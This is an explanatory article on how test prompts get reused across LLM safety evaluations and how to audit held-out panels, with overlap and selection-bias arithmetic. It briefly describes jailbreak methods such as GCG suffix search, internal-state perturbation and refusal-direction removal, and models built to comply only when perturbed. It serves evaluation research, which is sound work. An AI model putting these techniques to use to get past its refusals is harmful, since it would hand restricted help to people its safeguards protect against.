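# Reused test prompts in language model safety evaluation, and how to audit a held-out panel for them

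## What makes a test prompt held out

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. In most safety tests, evaluators send the model prompts that it ought to refuse, or harmless ones that it ought to answer, and count how often it does so. They use the count to estimate how the model will treat requests that no evaluator has tried. This estimate is sound only if the test prompts have not shaped the model, the method or the result under test. Researchers call prompts that meet this condition held out. Whether a prompt is held out depends on its history, which can be complicated if several projects have used it.

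### From prompts to a rate

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, lay out the steps of one common test, the jailbreak evaluation. A jailbreak is a way of rewriting a request so that a model complies where it would normally refuse. Researchers take a set of forbidden prompts, rewrite each one with the jailbreak, send the results to the model and score the responses for harm. A plain refusal test skips the rewriting. In either case a person or a second model acts as judge, and the judgements average out to a rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the attack success rate as

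ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the N test prompts xᵢ all aim at one harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to the i-th prompt, and the classifier c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Results depend a good deal on how the judge classifies replies. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that refuse and then answer anyway. On their safe prompts, one version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused fully 38% of the time and partially another 21.6%, so its refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Souly and colleagues use a finer score, (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, where "refused" is either 0 or 1 and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A reply that complies but contains nothing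 useful scores zero.

Whichever judge is used, the rate can be used to measure two different things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Safety claims nearly always concern the broader universe. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) describes behavioural safety evaluation as an estimate of how often a model produces harm on prompts from a fixed distribution. When prompts are reused, a score may be correct for those prompts but a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. A confidence interval that treats the reused prompts as a fresh random sample will not reveal this problem.

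### One file of 200 prompts

Suppose a research group keeps a prompt file, a stored list of test prompts used for one or more measurements. The file contains 200 harmful requests, numbered 1 to 200, for measuring refusal. Over a year, the group uses the file in four ways. One member fine-tunes a model, training it further on examples, and uses prompts 1 to 40 as examples of what to refuse. Another tests an intervention, a change to the model's internal activity that makes refusal more likely, and uses prompts 41 to 100 to choose the best of ten strengths. The group then measures the finished system's refusal rate on all 200 prompts. Finally, it trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort requests into harmful and harmless, and tests it on prompts 101 to 200 mixed with harmless requests.

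Any measurement made with prompts is a diagnostic, so the comparison of strengths, the refusal rate and the probe's accuracy are three diagnostics. A diagnostic's panel is the set of prompts it runs on. An exposure is any earlier use of a prompt, whether in training, fitting, selection or measurement, that could influence a later result. By the time the group measures refusal, prompt 17 has been exposed in training and prompt 70 in selection. A manifest is a machine-readable record of which prompts went into a use and in what role. With a manifest for each use, anyone could look up these exposures, but the group kept none and has to rely on what two colleagues remember.

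Say the finished system refuses 184 of the 200 requests, or 92%. Broken down by history, that might be all 40 of the training prompts, 57 of the 60 selection prompts and 87 of the remaining 100. The arithmetic behind the 92% is sound, yet 87% is probably the better estimate for a request nobody has tried. (Prompts 101 to 200 could also simply be harder, which the group would have to check.)

### Five public prompt sets

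Many studies draw their prompts from public sets, and five of these recur in research on reuse. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests that a language model generated, and Souly and colleagues count 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, officially split into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. StrongREJECT contains 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, each specific enough for a judge to check the answer. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe contrasts, to catch models that refuse too much. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), built for research on safety training, contains 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs over 16,851 distinct prompts in 14 categories of harm.

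These sets are related to other sets, some of them among the five. About a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours on existing sets, including AdvBench, and Ji and colleagues took their prompts from red-team data (records of people trying to provoke harmful answers) that other researchers had released. A group that trains on AdvBench and tests on StrongREJECT may therefore test on some of its training prompts, even though it uses a different set for each.

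### Prompts in both training and test

Prompts 1 to 40 in the example show the simplest form of reuse. A model trained on a request paired with the desired refusal may have learned to refuse that particular request, in which case its refusal in the test is weak evidence about how it handles other requests. This bias usually makes the model look better than it is on unseen prompts, but it would make the model look worse if the training data had paired the same requests with compliant answers. Researchers use the term "contamination" when exposure to test prompts in training makes a result an unreliable guide to unseen prompts.

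The amount of overlap with training data varies widely between test sets, even within a single study. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares its test prompts with the source of its safety training data. Of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 196 overlapped, 185 of them word for word, compared with 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts. The paper reports BeaverTails results only for the prompts that did not overlap. NIST has tried to prevent such overlap by keeping the test data in the evaluation programme it announced in July 2026 out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

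### Choosing a setting and scoring it on the same prompts

A prompt can stay out of training and still bias a score. The group in the example tried ten strengths of its intervention on prompts 41 to 100 and kept the one that scored highest. Each score depended partly on how well that strength worked and partly on luck in which 60 prompts the file contained, so choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as merit. If the group then reports the winner's score on the same prompts, the result still includes that luck. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) addresses this case by prohibiting the tuning of attacks or defences on the test behaviours, or on behaviours that mean the same thing.

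Research on model internals is especially prone to this problem because a model has dozens of layers and a researcher can try a probe on every one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that "the best of 29 layers looks good by chance." To measure this effect, the researchers randomly swapped the true and false labels within their pairs of statements, reran the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and recorded the best score each time. None of the 200 runs matched the real result.

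Selection on test prompts does not always change the result, but it can account for the whole effect. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, disclosed that half the prompts in one small test had also been used to choose the strength of an intervention, and a replication with separate sets gave the same result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated judges for clinical notes, a search for better instructions gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations that guided the search, but the gain did not appear on 47 held-out ones. The researchers could not have distinguished these two situations using only the scores on the selection prompts.

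The solution is to use separate prompts for each step. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced certain attention heads, small components inside a model, with fixed values to see what would happen. They used one set of prompts to choose the heads, a separate set to construct the replacement values, and held-out prompts only to measure the effect.

### Two diagnostics on one panel

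Prompts 101 to 200 took no part in training or selection, so the group can measure both the refusal rate and the probe's accuracy on them without biasing either number. The two results agree on these prompts, but they are not independent lines of evidence, because both depend on which prompts were chosen. If the hundred requests happen to be unusually blunt, they would be easy for the model to refuse and easy for the probe to classify, so both numbers would be high for the same reason, and a different hundred might have lowered both.

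Sharing prompts is not a mistake in itself. An evaluator who compares two models usually wants the same prompts for both, since otherwise one model may draw the easier questions. But it matters how researchers count the evidence. *Regimes* (2026), a study of a self-improvement procedure outside the safety field, drew all its data splits from one pool of 500 questions. It describes repeated success on a shared split as evidence that the discovery is repeatable, and explicitly says that this is not independent evidence of generalization. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which ran several panels of factual questions, audited the "exact union of 690 unique stimuli" across its major panels, so a question that appears in two panels counts once.

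*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a personal account of a project on recognising songs in concert recordings. One of the project's integrity checks compared a value in a manifest with the same value recomputed from stored data. The match seemed to confirm the value, but both copies came from the same contaminated computation, so the check showed only that they were consistent.

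### Held out for one claim and not for another

Whether a prompt is held out therefore depends on the claim it is used to test. For example, the group used prompt 70 to choose the strength of its intervention. The prompt is still held out for the claim that the fine-tuned model, without the intervention, refuses requests absent from its training, but not for the claim that the chosen strength raises the refusal rate to some figure. Meiklejohn calls a holdout "a promise about unavailable information" and ties the promise to a particular claim, a particular candidate system and the chain of decisions behind it. On this view, a prompt that has been exposed can still be used to test other claims. Even prompt 17, a training prompt, could help test whether an automated judge and a human reader agree on what counts as a refusal, provided nobody had used it to build or tune the judge.

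A published safety study by Jiang and colleagues provides another example, with a list of the same size. They built models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when a researcher perturbs their internal state. All judged evaluations drew on 200 HarmBench behaviours, none of which entered any training set. During training, however, the researchers monitored the model on the first 100 behaviours and used the results to decide which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep.

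| Diagnostic | HarmBench behaviours | Shared with checkpoint selection |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and compliance after training | all 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Attack on the model's internal state | first 100 | all |
| Compliance during harmful fine-tuning | first 60 | all |
| Sweep over interventions | first 24 | all |
| Direct harmful requests | numbers 140–199 | none |
| Requests in jailbreak wording | numbers 120–134 | none |

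Every row is held out of training, but only the last two are also wholly held out of selection. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction and add that selection did not use the outcomes of the later attacks, which reduces the concern but does not quite remove it. The checkpoint was selected partly on how readily it complied when a middle layer was perturbed in one fixed way, and the attack on the first 100 behaviours perturbs the same layer. Some of the checkpoint's luck on those behaviours during selection could therefore have carried over to the attack results.

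In more elaborate designs too, a prompt can be held out at one level but not the other. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) predicted model failures with a score fitted on some questions and tested on others, and it kept every variant of a test question out of the fitting. But it examined layers chosen in earlier analyses and did not repeat that choice separately within each test. The paper therefore says that its held-out questions control for the fitting of the score but are not a fully external test of the choice of layers.

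A researcher's decisions can also be a form of selection. If a researcher reads the failures on a test panel, drops a few awkward prompts, adjusts a threshold and runs the panel again, the panel has influenced the system even if no prompt entered the training data. Meiklejohn also counts the decision to stop once the score looks acceptable as selection. In principle, a holdout can be reused safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method for consulting one holdout many times while provably avoiding overfitting to it, provided the analyst accesses the data only through an algorithm that controls the answers. A researcher who reads the prompts directly from a file does not have this protection.

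### Names for the check

A manifest audit compares manifests to find prompts that occur in more than one. "Manifest audit" is a descriptive name, and searching for it will miss most of the relevant work because papers use many names for this kind of check. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a filter for malicious prompts, uses "contamination audit" for a check of training data against test sets. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) uses "overlap audit" and "split audit" for comparisons among its training, development and test data. It lists one overlap as intentional because a panel of 300 examples is a declared subset of the test set. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) applies an "anti-reuse audit" to the records of a finished experiment. The audit reported a failure, but the researchers found on inspection that the matching prompts were identical by design.

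The labels alone do not show how much a check covers. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) calls one of its studies a "task-instance-disjoint confirmation" and supports this with a "blocked lexical audit", a search for prompts with similar wording, but warns that two prompts on the same topic could still pass. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) uses "overlap management" to describe grouping variants of the same medical question. It reserves "full overlap audit" for a comparison with all of the evaluated models' training data, which it says is not available.

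## How one prompt file comes to serve several diagnostics

The group with the 200-prompt file reused its prompts because everyone worked from one list. Published studies come to share prompts in four main ways: researchers slice a list by position, draw random samples from it, reuse another project's test file, or use a new benchmark whose makers borrowed from an older one. Readers can often work out the overlap from slices and random samples using the paper alone. Inherited files and assembled benchmarks are harder to trace, because the same prompt can appear under a different name and researchers may not know where it came from.

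### Slices from one list

The easiest way to get a small panel from a large file is to take the first few prompts. This needs one line of code and no random seed, and it gives the same prompts every time. But two panels taken this way from the same file overlap as much as possible, because the longer one contains every prompt in the shorter one.

Jiang and colleagues sliced their list of 200 HarmBench behaviours in this way. They took every panel from the front except the red-team set, which combines their direct requests with those in jailbreak wording. They used the monitoring slice to guide their choice of checkpoint, and the compliance curves track how quickly harmful fine-tuning breaks a model. The table gives each panel's positions on the list, numbered from 0 to 199, and the number of behaviours each pair of panels shares.

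| | Monitoring | Main panel | Compliance curves | Sweep | Red-team set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (0–99) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Main panel (0–199) | 100 | 200 | 60 | 24 | 75 |
| Compliance curves (0–59) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Sweep (0–23) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Red-team set (120–134, 140–199) | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Although the red-team set shares nothing with the monitoring slice, all of it lies inside the main panel, so it is not a second sample alongside that panel. A reader who added the two together and counted 275 behaviours would count 75 of them twice. (The table counts behaviours, not wording. The 15 jailbreak prompts put a behaviour inside a template, such as a claim that the request is for academic research, so a search for identical text would miss them.)

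The researchers also reused the tail of the list. They used the same 60 direct requests for activation patching, an experiment that copies one model's internal state into another, and the first 25 of them to test GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes the model comply when appended to a request. They used the first 24 behaviours on the list for monitoring, the main panel, the compliance curves, the sweep, an attack on the model's internal state and a plot of its internal representations. If those 24 are unusual, that could affect all six results.

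Jiang and colleagues also trained an openly harmful reference model and chose its checkpoint by its results on 120 behaviours. The positions of these behaviours on the list matter as well as their number. The first 120 end just before the red-team set, but a selection from elsewhere on the list could overlap with it.

None of this reuse involves training. The researchers trained on other data, which they filtered against the evaluation behaviours and sliced by position. The first 4,000 rows of a file of harmful requests went into building the model, and rows from 4,500 onward supplied one of the later fine-tuning attacks. The 500-row gap ensures that the two slices share no rows, but they could still share a request if the file contains it twice. Such repetition is common enough to matter. AdvBench has 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so almost any two large slices of it would both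 include some.

### Random draws from one file

Random sampling usually produces less overlap than slicing from the front, but it seldom produces none. Suppose one researcher draws n₁ prompts from a file of N, and a colleague draws n₂ from the same file with a different random seed. Each prompt in the first panel has a chance of n₂/N of also being in the second, so the expected overlap is

n₁ × n₂ / N

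Two panels of 60 and 80 prompts drawn at random from the file of 200 will share 60 × 80 / 200 = 24 prompts on average. The standard deviation is about 3, so the overlap will usually fall between 18 and 30. If both panels were instead taken from the front of the file, they would share all 60 prompts in the smaller panel.

For the panels to share nothing, all of the second panel must come from the N − n₁ prompts that the first panel left behind. The chance of this is

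C(N − n₁, n₂) / C(N, n₂)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With panels of 60 and 80 the result is C(140, 80) / C(200, 80), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is negligible. Much smaller panels often overlap too. Two panels of 20 from the same file have only an 11% chance of sharing no prompt, and two panels of 10 have a 59% chance.

Two draws made with different seeds are therefore independent, but they can still share prompts. Using the same seed can be worse, because if both researchers shuffle the file with it and one takes the first 60 prompts while the other takes the first 80, the larger panel again contains every prompt in the smaller one.

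A single study can avoid the problem by splitting the file once. *Angular Steering* (2025), which presents a method for adjusting refusal by rotating a model's internal activity, divides the 520 AdvBench prompts into 416 for calibration and 104 for evaluation. It uses the calibration prompts to help locate the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But the split prevents overlap only for people who keep to it. If another group tested the same direction on its own random sample of 104 AdvBench prompts, it should expect about 83 of them (104 × 416 / 520) to be calibration prompts.

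### Test files from earlier projects

Researchers often take a test set from another project's code. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes a reasoning model safer with one edit to its internal activity, early in the reasoning it writes before answering. To check that the edit does not cause needless refusals, the paper tests it on a set called Benign-500. This set is the test portion of a demonstration file in the public release of CAST, an earlier project on steering refusal, and was not released as a benchmark. CAST took the instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for training language models.

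When a prompt file is reused, its faults are reused too. Some Alpaca instructions come with a separate input, such as a sentence to rewrite, but the CAST file kept only the instructions. 173 of its 500 items therefore lack the input they had in Alpaca, and a model may be asked to rewrite "the following sentence" with no sentence after it. Zhang and colleagues point out that every method in their comparison received the same prompts, so the flaw affects the absolute levels of refusal and usefulness but not the comparison between methods. That defence is fair for their purpose, but it would not help someone who quoted the refusal rate as an estimate for ordinary harmless requests.

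The CAST release also supplied a pool of 450 harmful test prompts and the prompts for the 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from which the method learned its edit. The pool derives from the June 2024 version of SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and covers 45 categories. The published version has 440 instructions in 44 categories, so Zhang and colleagues do not report their pool as the official set. They found no exact match between training prompts and test sets in their audit, but they still treat results on the pool as evidence from the same source as the training prompts. They rely on StrongREJECT for evidence from an independent source, after removing 40 of its 313 prompts because they had used those 40 in development.

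A study can also reuse another study's method for choosing prompts without copying its prompt file. An influential example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that removing one direction from a model's internal activity suppressed refusal in 13 chat models, and adding it induced refusal. The study drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, using 128 for training and 32 for validation, and paired them with equal numbers of harmless instructions from Alpaca.

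For each layer and each of several token positions, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity on the harmless training prompts from its average activity on the harmful ones. This gave a set of candidate directions, and they used the validation prompts to choose the best one. They then tested it on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, another public set, and on 159 behaviours from HarmBench's test split. Because HarmBench supplied both training and test prompts, they filtered the training and validation splits to remove any overlap with the evaluation sets.

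Later papers have used similar sources but drawn their own samples:

- *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) samples 100 harmful training prompts from the same four sets and tests on 100 from JailbreakBench.
- *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) adds JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT to the four sets, and divides its selection into 256 training, 463 validation and 512 test prompts.

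The splits differ in size, so neither paper reused the one from Arditi and colleagues unchanged. Still, all three papers draw on much the same prompts, and a prompt's role can change from one paper to the next. Arditi and colleagues used JailbreakBench only for testing, whereas the paper on sparsity includes its prompts in the pool that also supplies the training set. Someone who took a direction from that paper and followed the older practice of testing on JailbreakBench could be testing on prompts that had helped to create the direction.

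### Benchmarks assembled from older ones

The makers of a new benchmark often start by collecting prompts from existing ones. Souly and colleagues list where StrongREJECT's 313 prompts came from:

| Source | Prompts in source | Prompts in StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| New for StrongREJECT | – | 221 |
| DAN | 390 | 35 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 25 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 12 |
| HarmfulQ | 200 | 11 |
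| MasterKey | 45 | 3 |
| Jailbreaking via Prompt Engineering | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4 System Card | 16 | 3 |

The StrongREJECT paper gives AdvBench's share of the benchmark as roughly 10%, but the exact count of 25 prompts is 8%. Altogether, 92 prompts, or 29% of the benchmark, come from earlier sources. When selecting these prompts, the researchers compared numerical representations of their meaning to remove near-duplicates. This keeps the prompts in StrongREJECT distinct from one another, but the original of each borrowed prompt is still in the older set.

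Such links become visible when researchers combine several benchmarks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combines 200 prompts from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 500 from OR-Bench and 313 from StrongREJECT. Removing duplicates reduces the total from 1,973 to 1,946. StrongREJECT took 25 of its prompts from AdvBench, which could account for most of the 27 duplicates. If researchers split such a combined set at random without first removing duplicates, one copy of a prompt can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, under different benchmark names.

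Benchmark prompts can also end up in the judge's training data. Souly and colleagues trained a small open-source judge on model responses to 149 StrongREJECT prompts and 180 HarmBench prompts, and validated it on responses to another 74 and 60. If a study uses this judge on either benchmark, many of the test prompts may have been used to train the judge, even if they are new to the model under test. The judge could then be more accurate on those prompts than on other requests. To avoid this when comparing the judge with human raters, Souly and colleagues kept the prompts for that comparison out of its training data.

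### Why researchers reuse prompts

Part of the reason is that a shorter prompt list requires fewer responses. At each layer in their sweep, Jiang and colleagues tried three sizes of attack and a random control for each, so 24 prompts required 144 responses per layer and model. The full list of 200 would have required 1,200. For the compliance curves, they tested 60 prompts after every five steps of a 150-step training run. That required 1,800 responses per run, compared with 6,000 for the full list.

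Cost explains why these panels are small but not why they all start at the front of the list, since a different 24 prompts would have cost the same. The sweep could have avoided both the monitoring slice and the red-team set by using 24 of the 25 behaviours that lie outside them (100–119 and 135–139).

Comparability is a stronger reason. When two models or methods face the same prompts, researchers can look at the individual prompts on which they differ, which reveals smaller effects than comparing two overall rates. In a separate test of publicly released models, Jiang and colleagues shifted the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B along its refusal direction and, as a control, by the same amount in a random direction. Out of 60 harmful requests, the model complied with 16 under the first shift and 8 under the control. The results differed on only 8 prompts, and on all 8 the model complied only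 under the first shift. If the direction made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. If the same totals had come from two unrelated panels of 60, the chance would be about 7% under a standard test, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

Shared prompts also let researchers compare results across studies. Arditi and colleagues could compare their method's 79.2% success rate on one model with the 79.5% that HarmBench reported for GCG, because both figures came from HarmBench's behaviours and judge. With new prompts, they would have had to rerun every rival attack.

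Good prompts are also scarce. Souly and colleagues found that many existing prompts were vague, impossible to answer or not really forbidden. One prompt in MaliciousInstruct asks about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it. The older sources in the table contain 1,311 prompts in total, and StrongREJECT includes only 92 of them (7%). Some experiments can use even fewer. *Beyond a Single Direction* uses only harmful prompts that its model already refuses, because the removal of refusal can only be tested on those.

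With so few prompts, keeping every panel separate makes each estimate less precise. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate a jailbreak's score to within 0.046 on a 0-to-1 scale, with 90% confidence in the worst case. Splitting the set in half would widen that margin to about 0.066 for each half. A group that wants to compare several finished models on two diagnostics may reasonably prefer to run both on all 313 prompts, provided it has not used any of them to choose or tune one of the models.

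## How repeated use of the same prompts distorts results

A setting's score tends to be too high when researchers measure it on the same prompts they used to choose the setting. When two diagnostics share prompts, their results are not independent evidence. Simple formulas give the size of both effects, but the distortion is harder to calculate when researchers use each result to decide what to test next.

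### The best of several settings

Suppose a researcher tries k settings of an intervention, all with the same true refusal rate p, and tests each on n prompts. Assume for now that the prompts are a random sample of the requests of interest, that the settings' errors are independent, and that n is large enough to treat the measured rates as normally distributed. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the highest one exceeds p on average by

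√(p(1 − p)/n) × Mₖ

where Mₖ is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. Mₖ grows slowly, from 0.56 for two settings to 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With p = 0.5, n = 100 and k = 20, the standard deviation is 5 points and the expected excess is 5 × 1.87, or about 9 points. The researcher would report a refusal rate of about 59%, although every setting has a true rate of 50%.

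In practice, the errors are seldom independent, because the settings are tested on the same prompts and tend to succeed or fail on the same ones. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, a share ρ of each error's variance comes from a part common to all settings, and the rest comes from a part specific to one setting. The common part shifts every score equally and averages zero, so it does not affect which setting scores highest or contribute to the excess. Only the specific part produces an excess, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the excess from 9 points to about 4. At p = 0.5, two settings with that correlation give the same outcome on 90% of prompts, so the excess is noticeable even when the settings are very similar.

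The group with the 200-prompt file tried ten strengths on 60 prompts. If all ten had a true refusal rate of 87%, the formula gives an excess of 6.7 points with independent errors and 3 points with a correlation of 0.8. The group's system refused 95% of the selection prompts and 87% of the prompts that had played no part in training or selection, so selection could explain a good part of the 8-point gap. (The normal approximation slightly overstates the excess for rates this close to 100%.)

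When the settings truly differ, the winner wins partly on merit, so the excess is smaller. Hu and Tang (2026) derive a formula for this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the true rates have standard deviation s and the peculiar errors have standard deviation e, the excess is Mₖ × e²/√(s² + e²). In the example with 20 independent settings, a standard deviation of 5 points in the true rates (s = e = 5) would reduce the excess from 9.3 points to 6.6.

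Even a single candidate can produce this bias if the researcher keeps it only when it seems to help. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that truly makes things worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. If that standard deviation is 5 points, an intervention that lowers refusal by 5 points will appear to raise it about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is on average 7.6 points higher than the true effect.

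To check their model's predictions, Hu and Tang ran loops in which a Qwen language model rewrote its own instructions for a task. In each round, the language model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. They estimated the true gain on 600 separate questions. For rewrites kept in the first round, the gain measured on the selection set exceeded the estimated true gain by 9.1 points with 16 selection questions and by 3.2 points with 64, compared with predictions of 9.0 and 3.8. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. On one task, the difference was 12.9 points, compared with a prediction of 7.0.

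Researchers routinely make choices like these. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models defer to sources that endorse wrong answers, selected its intervention layers by the largest effect in each sweep. Selecting layers this way biases the reported effect only if that effect is measured on the same prompts as the sweep. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, describes a worse version, in which researchers try dozens of prompt formats and temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words) and report only the one that gave a significant result. With 24 independent tries at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%.

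A score on the selection prompts shows which candidate looked best during a search, but it usually matters more how well the whole search procedure would do on fresh data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these two questions. It proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates and splitting a separate pool of questions many times. In each split, one part sets the weight of each candidate and the other part scores the result. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, this approach sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat the default. Frank's replication showed that selection does not always matter this much.

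### Two diagnostics on overlapping panels

Now suppose a researcher runs two diagnostics, such as a refusal rate and a probe's accuracy, on n prompts each, and m of the prompts appear in both panels. Assume that the prompts are independent draws and that the two scores for the same prompt correlate at r. Scores for different prompts are then unrelated, so only the m shared prompts contribute to the covariance between the two averages, which is m × r × σ₁σ₂/n², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the item scores. Dividing by the standard deviations of the averages, σ₁/√n and σ₂/√n, gives

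correlation between the averages = (m/n) × r

With n = 100, m = 80 and r = 0.7, the correlation is 0.56. If the two diagnostics have equal variance and the researcher averages them into one safety score, the 200 measurements carry as much information as about 128 independent ones (200/(1 + 0.56)).

Reusing prompts matters most when a researcher takes agreement between diagnostics as confirmation. A single diagnostic overshoots its true value by more than one standard error about 16% of the time. Two independent diagnostics both do so only 2.5% of the time, but two with a correlation of 0.56 do so nearly 7% of the time. Each additional diagnostic helps less than the one before. Six diagnostics on the same 24 prompts, with item scores correlated at 0.7, produce 144 measurements that provide about as much information as 32 independent ones.

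The same correlation makes comparisons more sensitive, as in Jiang and colleagues' paired test of the refusal direction. In an extreme example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated how far a first step of training on insecure code, or on the same code presented as educational material, would push a model towards misaligned answers. It used the same 75 groups of prompts for both datasets, and the two sets of readings correlated at 0.9876. For estimating the overall level, the 150 readings therefore carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. But the difference between the datasets was half a standard deviation when the readings were paired by prompt group, and only 0.08 standard deviations when they were treated as unrelated samples.

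### Why the prompt is the unit of analysis

The same problem arises within one diagnostic if a researcher collects several answers to each prompt and counts every answer as separate evidence. Statisticians call this pseudo-replication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants. If all the completions answer the same prompt, they may give a precise estimate for that prompt but very little information about how much answers vary between prompts.

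*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, draws on survey statistics to measure the loss. With g answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, Kish's design effect is

1 + ρ(g − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With 100 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is then 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 answers were independent. Collecting more answers to the same 100 prompts could never make them worth more than 200 independent ones. The usual remedy, which *GYROval* takes from earlier work by Miller, is to average the answers to each prompt and calculate the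 standard error from those averages.

Collecting only one answer per prompt avoids pseudo-replication, but *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single answer may be far from a model's typical reply. A researcher with only one answer per wording cannot tell whether a difference comes from the wording or from chance. Repeated answers help separate the two, provided the analysis accounts for which prompt each answer belongs to.

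Sometimes the right unit of analysis is larger than a single prompt, because versions of one request are likely to share whatever makes it easy or hard to refuse. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social-bias tests, created 54 variations of each prompt and collected 25 answers to each variation. Its significance test randomly swaps results between conditions to see how large a difference chance could produce, keeping all 1,350 answers for a prompt together. The study of insecure code similarly based its paired tests on the 75 groups rather than the 195 rows of test data.

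Grouping prompts into larger units leaves fewer units to analyze. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from Cameron and Miller that standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, because with fewer they tend to underestimate the variance. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Grouping safety prompts by category of harm can easily cause this problem, since BeaverTails has 14 categories and StrongREJECT has six. The right unit also depends on the claim. *GYROval* treats each model as a unit when ranking models, so adding prompts does not increase the number of units.

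### When each result shapes the next question

So far, the researcher has listed the settings or diagnostics before seeing any results. In adaptive reuse, earlier results on the panel help to determine what the researcher tests next. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) gives formulas for the number of test items needed to keep every measured rate within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ:

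- One question needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) items.
- T questions fixed in advance need ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) items, all in one shared panel.
- T adaptive questions with a fresh panel each time need T × ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) items in total.

The table gives the results for a 95% probability, with the size of each panel rounded up.

| | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 185 | 738 |
| 20 fixed questions, one panel | 335 | 1,337 |
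| 20 adaptive questions, fresh panels | 6,700 | 26,740 |
| 100 fixed questions, one panel | 415 | 1,659 |
| 100 adaptive questions, fresh panels | 41,500 | 165,900 |

These bounds are conservative because they assume only that the items are independent and that each scores between 0 and 1, but comparing the rows is still informative. Asking 20 fixed questions takes less than twice as many prompts as asking one, while asking 20 adaptive questions with fresh panels takes 36 times as many.

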